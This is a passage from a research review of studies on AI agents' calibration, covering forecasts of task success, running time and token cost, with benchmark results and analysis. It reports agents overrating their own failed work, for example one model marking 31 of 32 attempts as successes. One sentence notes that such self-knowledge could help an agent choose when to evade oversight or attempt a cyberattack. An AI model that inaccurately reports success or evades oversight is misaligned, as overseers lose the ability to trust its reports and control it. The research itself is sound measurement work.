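Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at discrimination, meaning they tended to give higher chances of success to the tasks they went on to complete. To test whether more capable models forecast better, the researchers ordered the models in each family by their scores on four benchmarks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, and discrimination seemed to improve. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still discriminated less well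 than several Llama and GPT models.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had each model attempt each task up to 32 times, because a single attempt can't show whether a forecast of 80% was wrong or just unlucky. The agents worked by typing commands in a terminal. They forecast their success from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged five forecasts per task. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2, a large model with openly available weights, succeeded 73% of the time and was overconfident by 13 percentage points. Of two small models, Tmax-9B succeeded 55% of the time and was overconfident by 22 points, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 42% of the time and was overconfident by 38 points.

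Adding each gap to the corresponding success rate gives average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%. These forecasts span 9 percentage points, compared with 31 for the success rates. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, has a success rate 13 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's and an average forecast about 3 points lower. It is therefore less overconfident mainly because it succeeds more often.

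Some of these forecasts seem to reflect how hard a task looks, regardless of which model attempts it. On a task called "token-auth-websocket", GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, "mlflow-register", the two models' forecasts did differ. GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and solved it 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and solved it once.

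All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder task set, but by less than their success rates fell, so overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points. This is the hard-easy effect again, in a weak form. GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score of the three on the easier set, at 0.21. A forecaster who knew only the model's overall success rate and stated 73% every time would have scored slightly better, at about 0.20.

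### Nine contracts

Overconfidence does harm only if the agent acts on it. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine paid programming contracts in a row, with $1 to win or lose on each. For each contract, the model stated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. It wrote the program and learned the result only if it accepted. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, so by the ninth the model could look back on up to eight results.

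To give every model the same odds, the researchers used only the 271 tasks that all models had solved and the 193 that all had failed. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, and the researchers ran one trial for each, filling it with random tasks from the two groups. As a result, exactly half of the contracts at each position were solvable. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit for those two models. Because the design excludes tasks that only some models solved, the contracts were probably easier to tell apart than everyday programming jobs.

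A model's expected profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts it accepts and the share of unsolvable contracts it accepts. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures. Its forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of what it was offered, the ideal rate, and its profit rose. But it was no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones than at the start, and its forecasts had fallen only somewhat.

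A model's profit can rise even if it gets no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model accepts 95% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones, and earns 2.5 cents per contract. It then sets a stricter cut-off, accepts 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 15 cents per contract. Its forecasts may rank the contracts exactly as before, with the stricter cut-off only excluding more of those near the bottom.

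The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, which gained most, showed the same pattern. Their profits rose a lot, but their discrimination improved only slightly. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and several smaller models became worse at ranking contracts with experience.

No model's average forecast fell to 50%, even though half of the contracts were unsolvable. Part of this may be reasonable caution, because eight results are not much evidence. For example, an agent whose initial confidence is equivalent to eight successes in ten past tasks should forecast 12/18, or 67%, after succeeding on four of eight contracts. But the small sample doesn't justify forecasts that barely moved. The researchers had also told the models that a failure on an accepted contract "indicates that you were overconfident".

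### Rational decisions from wrong probabilities

The most important result of the contract experiment is that the models made roughly rational decisions, given the probabilities they stated. An agent that cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a chance of success p above 50%, because its expected profit is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars. If it believes its chance is 80%, it will accept and expect to earn 60 cents. If the true chance is 40%, it will lose 20 cents on average, even though it followed the right rule, because its estimate was too high.

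Barkan and colleagues tested the models' rationality in two ways. They first checked whether each model accepted contracts above some cut-off probability and declined those below it. A rational agent may change its cut-off as it wins or loses money, so they found the best-fitting cut-off for each level of profit so far. Nearly all of each model's decisions were consistent with these cut-offs.

They then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model valued money. At the cut-off p, an agent with a profit of w dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it puts on having w dollars, then:

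p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 fixes the scale, and the other values can then be calculated one by one. For example, a cut-off of 70% at zero profit gives u(−1) = −2.33, so losing a dollar would count for 2.33 times as much as gaining one. By this measure, every model was risk-averse at every level of profit. Most were less risk-averse once they had lost more than $2, which loosely resembles people's greater willingness to gamble when they are behind.

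The researchers treat it as a further sign of rationality that u always rose with profit. This adds little, because the equation can be rearranged to:

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

If one step up in profit has a positive value, the next must too, for any cut-offs between 0 and 1. The real evidence is that the models applied their cut-offs so consistently. But each model wrote its forecast immediately before its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen a decision to fit the forecast.

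High cut-offs may also have causes other than risk aversion. The researchers told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about. A model could also reasonably set a higher cut-off to compensate for forecasts that had proved too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 may have done something like this, since its acceptance rate dropped much more than its forecasts. If so, it partly corrected for its overconfidence when deciding which contracts to accept, although the probabilities it stated were still inflated.

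The errors in the probabilities cost the models money in two ways. GPT-4.1 lost mainly because its forecasts were too high across the board. Once Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, the overall level of its forecasts no longer did much harm, and most of its remaining shortfall came from ranking the contracts badly. A stricter cut-off can correct for forecasts that are too high overall, but not for bad ranking.

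Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent that knows which of its actions will fail could also choose better when to attempt a cyberattack or evade oversight, so self-knowledge matters for misuse and misalignment risks as well as for usefulness.

### Forecasts before and after a long task

Kaddour and colleagues used longer tasks, sampling 100 from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Separate agents made the forecasts, as in the authentication repair. One made its forecast before the work began, when it could read the code and its history but could not run or change anything. Others judged the run while it was in progress. Another gave its forecast after the work ended, when it could see the task and the finished patch.

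| Average forecast of success | Before | At 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success on almost every task. Its Brier score was 0.77, and a constant forecast of 100% would have scored 0.78. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it, but a constant forecast of 35% would have scored better, at 0.23. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts for runs that failed were at least 70%, while only 11% of forecasts for runs that succeeded were below 30%.

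Forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch did, but none of the differences is significant. The AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the difference is in the same direction for all three models, but if there were no real difference, this would happen about one time in four by chance.

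Seeing the solution didn't clearly help agents predict whether it would succeed. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking patch may distract the reviewer from what made the task hard. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the programmer would need to know the exact name of an option in another piece of software. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

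In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT put the average chance of success at 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini put it at 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. A second opinion from another developer's model might not help much. Before work began, the three models' forecasts were on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A prompt that told reviewers to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

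Agents do better at the related job of picking the best of several attempts at one task. Suvarna and colleagues had models choose which of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task was most likely to have passed. Unlike Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, the models saw the commands and their output. On the easier task set, a random choice would pass 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. GLM-5.2's choices passed 65% of the time and those of the two small models 54 to 55%. Each model scored every attempt separately, and its highest-scored attempt counted as its choice, so a model that rated every attempt too highly could still choose well. On "mlflow-register", Qwen3.5-9B marked 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, although only one had passed.

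### Does confidence rise or fall during the work?

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It gave a new forecast of its success after every call and a final one after submitting its solution. The researchers told the agents that they would be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, not on their success, and that some tasks might be impossible.

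All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the agents' forecasts to improve as they got to know each task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

Kaddour and colleagues instead found that confidence fell during the run for all three models, as the table shows. It fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. By three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 points. The authentication repair that opens their paper was an exception, with the estimate rising from 72% to 78% midway.

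The two studies asked for forecasts in very different ways:

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the forecast | The agent doing the work | A separate agent on the same model |
| What it had seen | Its own run, including its earlier forecasts | The task and another agent's partial run |
| When it gave the forecast | After every tool call | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run |
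| Claude models | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5 and others | Opus 4.5 |
| OpenAI models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 (at two reasoning settings) | GPT-5.2-Codex |

Who makes the forecast could explain much of the disagreement. An agent that has already written "75%" twenty times can see those numbers and its own reasons for thinking the approach will work. A separate agent is seeing the run for the first time. Kaddour and colleagues also told the separate agent to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which encourages it to find fault. It may also have marked down a patch simply because it was unfinished.

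The timing of the forecasts may matter just as much. Barkan and colleagues averaged forecasts by the number of tool calls, and when an agent finished early, they carried its last forecast forward. The average at step 50 therefore mixes agents still at work with agents that had already submitted a solution and presumably thought it worked. If confidence jumps at the end of a run, this average will climb as more agents finish, even if confidence is flat or falling in the middle of each run. Kaddour and colleagues took their last forecast during the run at the 75% mark, before any such jump. When a new agent then judged the finished patch, the average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 17% to 61%.

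The same agent could therefore produce both results, doubting its success midway through the work and being confident at the end. The studies also used different models, which could partly explain the difference. But models from three developers all lost confidence in the second study, so the way of asking is the more likely cause. Researchers could settle the question by asking the working agent and an observer for forecasts at the same points of the same runs.

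The studies agree more closely that these changes do little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. In Kaddour and colleagues' runs, average confidence fell by almost the same amount for successes and failures, and the two averages stayed within 5 points of each other. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run, but this is based on only 22 successes.

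In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the Sonnet models first got better at telling runs that would succeed from runs that would fail, then got worse at it than they had been at the start. Their forecasts rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap between the two widened and then narrowed. Several of these models recovered when they reviewed the submitted solution. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting than after their first tool call. These forecasts would be little help to a developer who wants to stop hopeless runs early. Lin and colleagues also found that agents recognize failure late.

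### Newer models

All the models in these two studies predate mid-2026. There is less evidence on newer models, but it suggests that they don't all err in the same direction. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's early study with rebuilt programs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results by about 20% on average and gave themselves high scores even on failed runs.

The researchers then repeated the test with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10%. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

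This isn't enough to show that Claude Opus 5 tends to rate itself modestly, because its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average. That left it almost no room to overrate itself, so any error in its ratings would tend to be downwards. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed 82% on average. Both models did very badly on only one program, the source code of the PHP language. They rated themselves at around 70 on it, but their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

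The question had changed too. The older models had to rate themselves in the same turn as the work, based on their "own sense of effort", which could mean how hard they had tried. The newer models were asked separately afterwards, "How well did you do?", and may have taken this as a hint that something was wrong. The researchers would have to ask the same models both questions to separate the effect of the model from that of the question.

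Factual questions give a rougher measure of overconfidence that covers the latest models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. The firm calculates the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. It calls this the hallucination rate, but the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

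That rate varies widely. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which also answered more questions correctly. For November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Between the two measurements, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so Astra's increase from 51% to 59% may not reflect a real change in the models.

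The lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' current list are 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The next lowest, 8%, is for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a model can score well on this measure without much knowledge. A very accurate model can also still guess. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

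A guess is weaker evidence of overconfidence than a stated probability, because a model may answer even when it estimates only a 20% chance of being right. Ordinary grading rewards such guesses. But an agent that guesses a fact wrong and bases its next ten steps on it will cause the same trouble as one that was sure.

### Other tasks and other measures of confidence

Nearly all of these tests use programming or terminal tasks, because software can automatically check whether an agent succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead tests an agent on household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. The agent, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded about 20% of the time. In a trial of 64 tasks with the model's randomness turned off, it predicted exactly a 50% chance of success at the start of every task. Its forecasts were therefore about 30 percentage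 points too high overall and didn't show which tasks it was more likely to complete.

When the researchers pooled its forecasts from all steps, however, the AUROC was 0.78, which would be excellent by the standards of the coding studies. This figure can be misleading because failed runs tend to be longer, so most of the late steps come from runs that fail. A rule that lowers the forecast at every step, regardless of what the agent is doing, can score just as well. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing forecasts made at the same step.

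A model's stated probability may also leave out information that the model has. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicted agents' success from the activity inside their neural networks as they chose their actions. On tasks in three programming languages, this worked better than methods based on surface features of the models' text. But the models were small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a signal that researchers can find in a network isn't necessarily one that the model uses. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the stated probabilities predicted the models' decisions well, which suggests that they were meaningful.

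It is also unclear whether people would do better. Neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues asked human programmers to predict their success on the same tasks. Barkan and colleagues note that having people complete such long coding tasks would be far more expensive than giving them a quiz. They cite a study by the psychologist Trent Cash and colleagues, who asked people and language models about trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The models could tell which questions they would get right about as well as people could, or better.

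## Tests of agents' forecasts of time, tokens and money

Agents usually overestimate how much time they will need but underestimate how many tokens they will use. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word, and developers pay for models by the token.

### Forecasts of running time

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing a function, summarizing a text or solving a puzzle. Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would take. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. At the median, GPT-5's estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times.

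The overestimates of 4 to 7 times in the paper's summary apply only to these two models. The other two, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, are small models that ran on the researcher's own hardware, and they mostly underestimated, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78. Hardware may be part of the reason. Garikaparthi notes that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and a model can't detect which kind of machine it is running on. An estimate of 10 seconds would be too long for the first machine and too short for the second.

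OLMo3-7B's estimates did not correlate with its actual times. They were 1.8 times the actual time on easy tasks but only 0.39 times on the hardest, as one would expect if the model gave similar estimates for every task. GPT-5 did better, with a correlation of 0.55.

GPT-5 seems to have estimated duration from how hard a task looked. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder was slightly quicker, such as 9.4 seconds against 10.1, and GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two of them. However, difficulty is usually a sensible guide to duration, and models were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, so the result doesn't show that this is a bad rule of thumb.

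People also tend to overestimate how long tasks this short will take, so longer tasks make a better comparison. Garikaparthi tested six longer tasks, including building a web page and debugging a project with several files, and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. Six tasks are too few to conclude much more.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects that can take hours. All three agents typically overestimated, but by different amounts:

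| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Slope of forecast against running time | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The average ratio is a geometric mean, so a forecast of twice the actual time and a forecast of half the actual time cancel out. The typical miss ignores direction, so both count as a miss of 2.

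An agent's forecasts can be wrong because they are all too long by the same factor, or because they vary too little from task to task. To separate the two errors, the researchers fitted the same kind of line as in their early study with rebuilt programs:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(running time)

Even if the slope β is 1, forecasts can be wrong by a constant factor, which α captures. With a slope of 0.89, a task ten times as long gets a forecast 7.8 times as long, and with a slope of 1.12 it gets one 13 times as long. All three agents' forecasts were therefore close to proportional to task length.

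Sol's main error was consistent overestimation, which a user could correct by dividing every forecast by 3. If its errors are roughly lognormal, this would reduce its typical miss from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.5. Dividing Astra's and Fable 5.1's forecasts by their average ratios would help little, because many of their forecasts were far too high and many others far too low. Their typical miss would still be at least a factor of 2.

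These slopes are much higher than the 0.24 and 0.19 in the early study. The models and the way of asking were different, but the range of tasks probably matters too. An agent can easily tell that a research project will take longer than an exam question, but two programs it has to rebuild may look equally long. A slope near 1 over 222 varied tasks doesn't mean that an agent can tell which of two similar jobs will take longer.

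Giving agents more information didn't reliably improve their forecasts. In another preliminary study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a description of a program to rebuild, then its documentation, then a workspace where the models could try it. Sol's forecasts were already too long and became longer with each addition. Kahneman and Tversky had warned that knowing a project in detail can make a forecast worse, but they expected the details to lead to underestimates.

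### Whose time the agent forecasts

An agent might overestimate its running time because it forecasts how long a person would take. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whose time they asked about in 4,100 fresh sessions with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for "a skilled human professional" as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. Small changes in wording, such as "finish" for "complete", shifted the forecasts by only about 10%.

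The agents therefore don't simply give their estimate of the human time as their own. Neither forecast that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but on long ones they forecast that they would be roughly ten times faster, and sometimes far more. Fable 5 forecast that it would take 8 hours to rebuild LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, and that a person would take 4,000 hours. The main exception was operating a desktop computer, where both agents forecast that a skilled person would be faster.

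The agents also gave different reasons for their forecasts of a person's work and of their own. They listed the steps of the work when forecasting for themselves, which is the inside view, but when forecasting for a person they occasionally named the programmer who originally wrote the software, which is a crude form of the outside view. This difference is understandable, since training text contains many accounts of how long human projects took and probably far fewer of how long agents' runs took.

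An earlier study with the same two models found that their forecasts were fairly close to their actual running times for long tasks but much too high for short ones. The models therefore overestimated most on the tasks where they expected no advantage over a person.

### What agents know about elapsed time

A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer from what it reads how much time has passed. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took each agent's finished runs on 23 tasks and asked the agent, "How long did it take you to complete this task?" They then removed more and more of the evidence of how much time had passed.

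Agents' time estimates were almost exactly right when they had a tool that reported the elapsed time. They were nearly as good when the agents had no tools, and when they had only a copy of the transcript. The estimates became much worse once the researchers deleted timestamps and other time cues from the transcript. Sol's estimates went from typically being off by a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38, and the typical error for Fable 5.1 and Astra rose to a factor of about 2.6.

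For Sol and Astra, most of this error came from exam questions. Without those questions, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable 5.1. The transcript of a longer job shows how much the agent did, which is a rough guide to how long the job took. In a preliminary study, the number of events in the transcript tracked running time at least as well as the agents' own estimates did. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with running time and the agents' estimates had a correlation of 0.86. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48.

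These tests are about memory, but they suggest why forecasting is hard. Before a run starts, an agent doesn't yet have the record it could use to work out its speed.

An agent that can check a clock can keep to a set time even if it can't forecast how long a task will take. When the researchers asked Astra to work for a given time, it typically finished within a factor of 1.18 of that time, but its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.9.

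### Forecasts of token use

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models forecast how many tokens they would use on each of 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The forecasting agent could read the code and run the existing tests, but it was told to estimate token use without attempting the repair. It gave separate figures for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. It also had to break its estimate down by phase, such as reading the code, debugging and checking the result.

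Every model underestimated both input and output tokens. The error was larger for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even on repairs that used millions. The forecasts were also poor predictors of which repairs would use the most tokens. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even these forecasts explained only about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in use.

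Part of the variation in token use is impossible to predict. Each model attempted each repair four times. On average, the attempt that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' ratings of how long a programmer would need were also a poor guide to the tokens agents used, with a rank correlation of only 0.32.

Random variation makes forecasts miss, but it doesn't explain why they were nearly always too low. A skewed distribution of costs could explain part of the bias, because the most likely cost would be below the average. But if the highest cost in four attempts is typically twice the lowest, the most likely cost is only about 15% below the average.

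The prompt might also have biased the forecasts, since it included a worked example that ended with an estimate of 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the example, but only on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, because most of the other models didn't follow the instruction to make an estimate once the example was removed. Both models underestimated even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had evidently helped, perhaps by showing them how large the numbers could be.

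A forecast like this can cost more than it is worth. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on forecasting a repair as on making it. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on the forecast as on the repair, but its forecasts correlated only moderately well with actual use. A developer might use such a forecast to flag jobs that look expensive, but using it as a spending limit would cut off many runs before they finished.

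### Forecasts of the remaining budget

Lin and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve once the work is under way. They recorded runs by five models in four settings: Sokoban, where the agent pushes boxes around a grid; Search-R1, where it answers questions by searching for information; SWE-bench, where it repairs software; and Warehouse, where it manages a simulated company's stock and cash. When they replayed a run, the model gave a range for its remaining budget at each turn or answered "impossible".

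For runs that succeeded, a range that contained the true remaining amount R earned:

1 − (width of the range) / R

A range earned nothing if it missed the true value or was wider than R. Suppose an agent needs another 5,000 tokens. The range 4,000 to 6,000 earns 0.6, and the range 4,900 to 5,100 earns 0.96. The range 3,000 to 4,500 earns nothing because it misses, as does 1,000 to 9,000 because it is too wide.

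The prompts for the token budgets asked for the tightest ranges that would still cover the true amount, but didn't set a confidence level such as 90%. The low hit rates on software repairs are therefore weaker evidence of overprecision than they seem, because a model may have chosen a narrower range despite the higher chance of a miss.

The forecast ranges were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and setting, at every stage of the run. Within a setting, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Forecasts changed during the run but didn't reliably become more accurate.

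Warehouse is the only one of the four settings that involves money. It uses 22 weeks of sales data from a US electronics distributor, and the agent has to reach a cash target within limits on spending, time and storage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true values 50.2% of the time, and the other models' ranges did so between 17.3% and 35.9% of the time.

The researchers also compared the middle of each range with a simple extrapolation that assumed the company would keep using resources at the same rate. The models usually forecast storage better than the extrapolation did. For spending, the extrapolation was often about as good, even though the model could see its own earlier decisions and presumably had some idea of what it would do next.

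### Stopping runs that will fail

Lin and colleagues found that agents were slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

The forecasts could still save tokens. The researchers calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model answered "impossible":

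| | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | Wrong "impossible" answers during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

In return, the success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

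To see whether that is worthwhile, suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and uses the same number of tokens on every run. Stopping early saves half the tokens on the 30% that fail, which is 15% of the total, and lowers the success rate to 67%. The number of tokens used per completed task falls by about 11%. That would suit a developer with many low-stakes tasks, but not one who loses far more money from each missed success than the tokens cost. This calculation leaves out the tokens used to make the forecasts.

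Savings reached 64% despite such late recognition of failure, probably because they were concentrated in certain settings. They were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero in Search-R1, where runs were short. In Warehouse, the researchers made half the cases unreachable by changing the cash target or the limits after the run, sometimes by a wide margin. Such cases are probably easier to recognize early than a software repair that is slowly going wrong, so savings in ordinary use could be smaller.

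### Forecasts from past runs

Another approach is to forecast from the records of earlier runs. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical predictor on records from a collection of 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks. The predictor needs no extra calls to a language model and updates its forecast as a run proceeds.

Each time an agent calls its model, it normally sends the whole history of the run again, and those tokens are billed again. If one part of a run adds g tokens to the history and n calls follow, those calls use an extra n × g tokens in total. The predictor therefore estimates how many calls remain and how fast the history is growing, as well as the total cost.

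The predictor had little advantage before a run began. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, its average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecasts. Averaged over all models and task sets, its error at this stage was 2.2% larger than that of the best competing method. Once the run was under way, its error in forecasting the remaining cost was 28% smaller than the best competitor's. Records of past runs weren't enough to predict in advance which attempt would go badly, but they helped the predictor use early signs from the run.

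Ouyang and colleagues also included the simplest form of the outside view, a forecast equal to the median of past runs by the same model on the same set of tasks. Even with knowledge of the particular task, GPT-5.4's own forecasts for software repairs had errors only 6% smaller than those of the median, averaged over four points before and during the run.

The study gives better evidence of overprecision than the replayed runs, because agents had to state a range that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. At the start of a task, their ranges contained it 52.7% of the time. The predictor's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time but were more than twice as wide as the agents'. After work began, the agents' ranges for the remaining cost contained the true value 77.0% of the time, and the predictor's did so 91.2% of the time.

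Past runs are useful only if they resemble the new task. The predictor's errors on a type of task missing from its training records were 31 to 47% larger than those of the agents' own forecasts. After the researchers added records of 20 tasks of that type, its errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the agents'. Planners who use reference-class forecasting face the same problem when they choose which past projects to compare with.

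### Why the errors point in opposite directions

None of these studies asked the same agent to forecast both time and tokens for the same task. The agents whose time forecasts appear in the table above are newer than the eight models that underestimated their tokens, and they worked on a wider range of tasks. These differences may explain some of the contrast. But both patterns appear in models from several developers or several generations, so other causes are worth investigating.

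Agents may overestimate how long they will take because they base their forecasts on how long people take. This is a conjecture, though the evidence for it is fairly good. Garikaparthi found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o predicted tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that they finished in a few seconds. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated most on short tasks, where they also expected to be no faster than a person. On long tasks, they expected to be much faster than a person, and their forecasts were more accurate. An agent that started from a human time and adjusted it too little on short tasks would produce this pattern.

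The same pattern could arise if agents underestimate how fast they generate text, or if they allow a fixed amount of time for starting up and checking. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say that their experiments can't determine where an agent's sense of time comes from. Researchers could test whether agents start from human times by giving the agents records of their own speed. If the agents then stopped overestimating on short tasks, they had probably lacked that information and relied on human times instead.

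**Token estimates that leave out re-reading and failed attempts**

Bai and colleagues broke down Claude Sonnet 4.5's costs and found that re-reading text the model had already seen was the largest cost in every phase, even though providers charge much less for this than for new text.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, makes 40 model calls, and adds 2,000 tokens to the history after each call. By the last call, it has sent 88,000 tokens of distinct text. But each call resends the whole history, so the total input is 1.96 million tokens. An agent that counted each piece of text only once would underestimate its input by a factor of about 22.

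It is still a conjecture that agents make this particular mistake. The conjecture fits the finding that forecasts were worst for input tokens, but the mistake can't be the whole cause because agents underestimated their output too. Lin and colleagues' instructions for software repairs gave the agent its token count for each turn, excluding re-read history, but its forecasts were still too low. The agent knew roughly how many tokens a turn used, so it probably underestimated how many turns it would need.

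Failed attempts are an obvious reason why a repair takes more turns than planned. Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more in the most expensive attempts at a repair. Models also used more tokens on the 100 repairs that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, with a difference of about 2 million tokens for Kimi K2 and less than half a million for GPT-5. It is not known how far agents allow for this extra work, but the prompt listed debugging and repeated coding as phases to estimate, so they can't have ignored them completely.

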